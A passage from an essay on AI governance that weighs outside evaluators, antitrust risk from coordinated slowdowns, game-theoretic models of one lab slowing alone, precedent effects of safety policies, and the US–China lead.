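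An evaluator with an employee's access could compare a company's claims about its safety share with the jobs its chips actually run. At OpenAI, it could do this only if the agreed scope covers compute. Neither arrangement binds the company to a safety share, so an evaluator that found the share falling could report the drop but not call it a violation. But such an evaluator could have asked OpenAI in 2023 how it was counting its 20 percent and published the answer.

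Evaluators could also help rivals pace. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outsiders who track a company's unreleased models shorten the delay before competitors learn that the company has sped up. In the example above, with a hazard of 0.6 percent a month, cutting that delay from six months to three would make pacing possible. A right to postpone publication works against this, because even an accurate report is no use to a rival deciding whether to keep pacing if it arrives six months late.

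### Antitrust law

Developers that agreed on a common rule could face lawsuits from their own customers. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

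Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of banning it outright. Gan would treat limits on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A shared limit on capability research is the difficult case. It would free chips to serve customers but make them wait longer for better models, and a subscriber could complain about that wait.

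Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for agreements on testing and monitoring. A limit on speed would be safer as a law, since companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement either, because each can watch its rival and respond. But the September suit treats public statements as evidence of an agreement, so even responding to a rival in this way could be legally risky if executives talk about it.

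### Does slowing down alone backfire?

Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone would fall behind and lose its influence and its ability to do useful safety research. Gan's model allows a partial test of this claim. In it, one of three labs cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute and keeps it there, and its rivals then choose their best responses.

The rivals slow a little, from 50 to 44 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent. If all three labs had made the cut, it would have fallen to 40 percent, so one lab alone achieves 28 percent of the possible reduction. By Gan's formulas, the slower lab finishes about 14 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 15 percent, which is a large loss of influence.

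Slowing down lowers the lab's expected payoff by only about 3 percent after discounting. Its expected stake if there is no catastrophe falls by 28 percent, but its chance of surviving rises from 25 to 35 percent. A developer that gave even a little weight to other people's lives would choose to slow down. This result depends heavily on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, because a lab that thinks catastrophe unlikely gains much less from preventing it. It also depends on the rivals, which may speed up instead if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

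Losing safety research capacity is a better argument against a long pause than against a short one. Researchers at a company 14 months behind would be studying models that its rivals had already replaced, and lower revenue would eventually mean fewer chips. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 carries much less of that risk. A rule that takes compute from customers for safety work doesn't slow capability research, at least until the lost revenue reduces how many chips the company can buy. Anthropic's argument therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse a modest share of compute for safety, and it would not have justified OpenAI's failure to deliver one.

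A developer can also influence others by setting a precedent. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had done so. Governments in California, New York and the European Union built on the same idea. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic's weaker 2026 version will spread in the same way. Anthropic's argument for abandoning its promise leaves out this risk.

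The same objection applies to countries. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China got close. Racing also protects the lead less than it seems to, because Chinese hackers might steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it.

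A developer could avoid much of the danger of slowing alone by promising to slow for as long as its rivals do. Anthropic's remaining promises partly work this way, but they require clear or strong evidence about competitors, which the company admits it will often lack. METR now has staff or assessors working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be the first outside organization able to supply some of that evidence, if both companies let it publish its findings.
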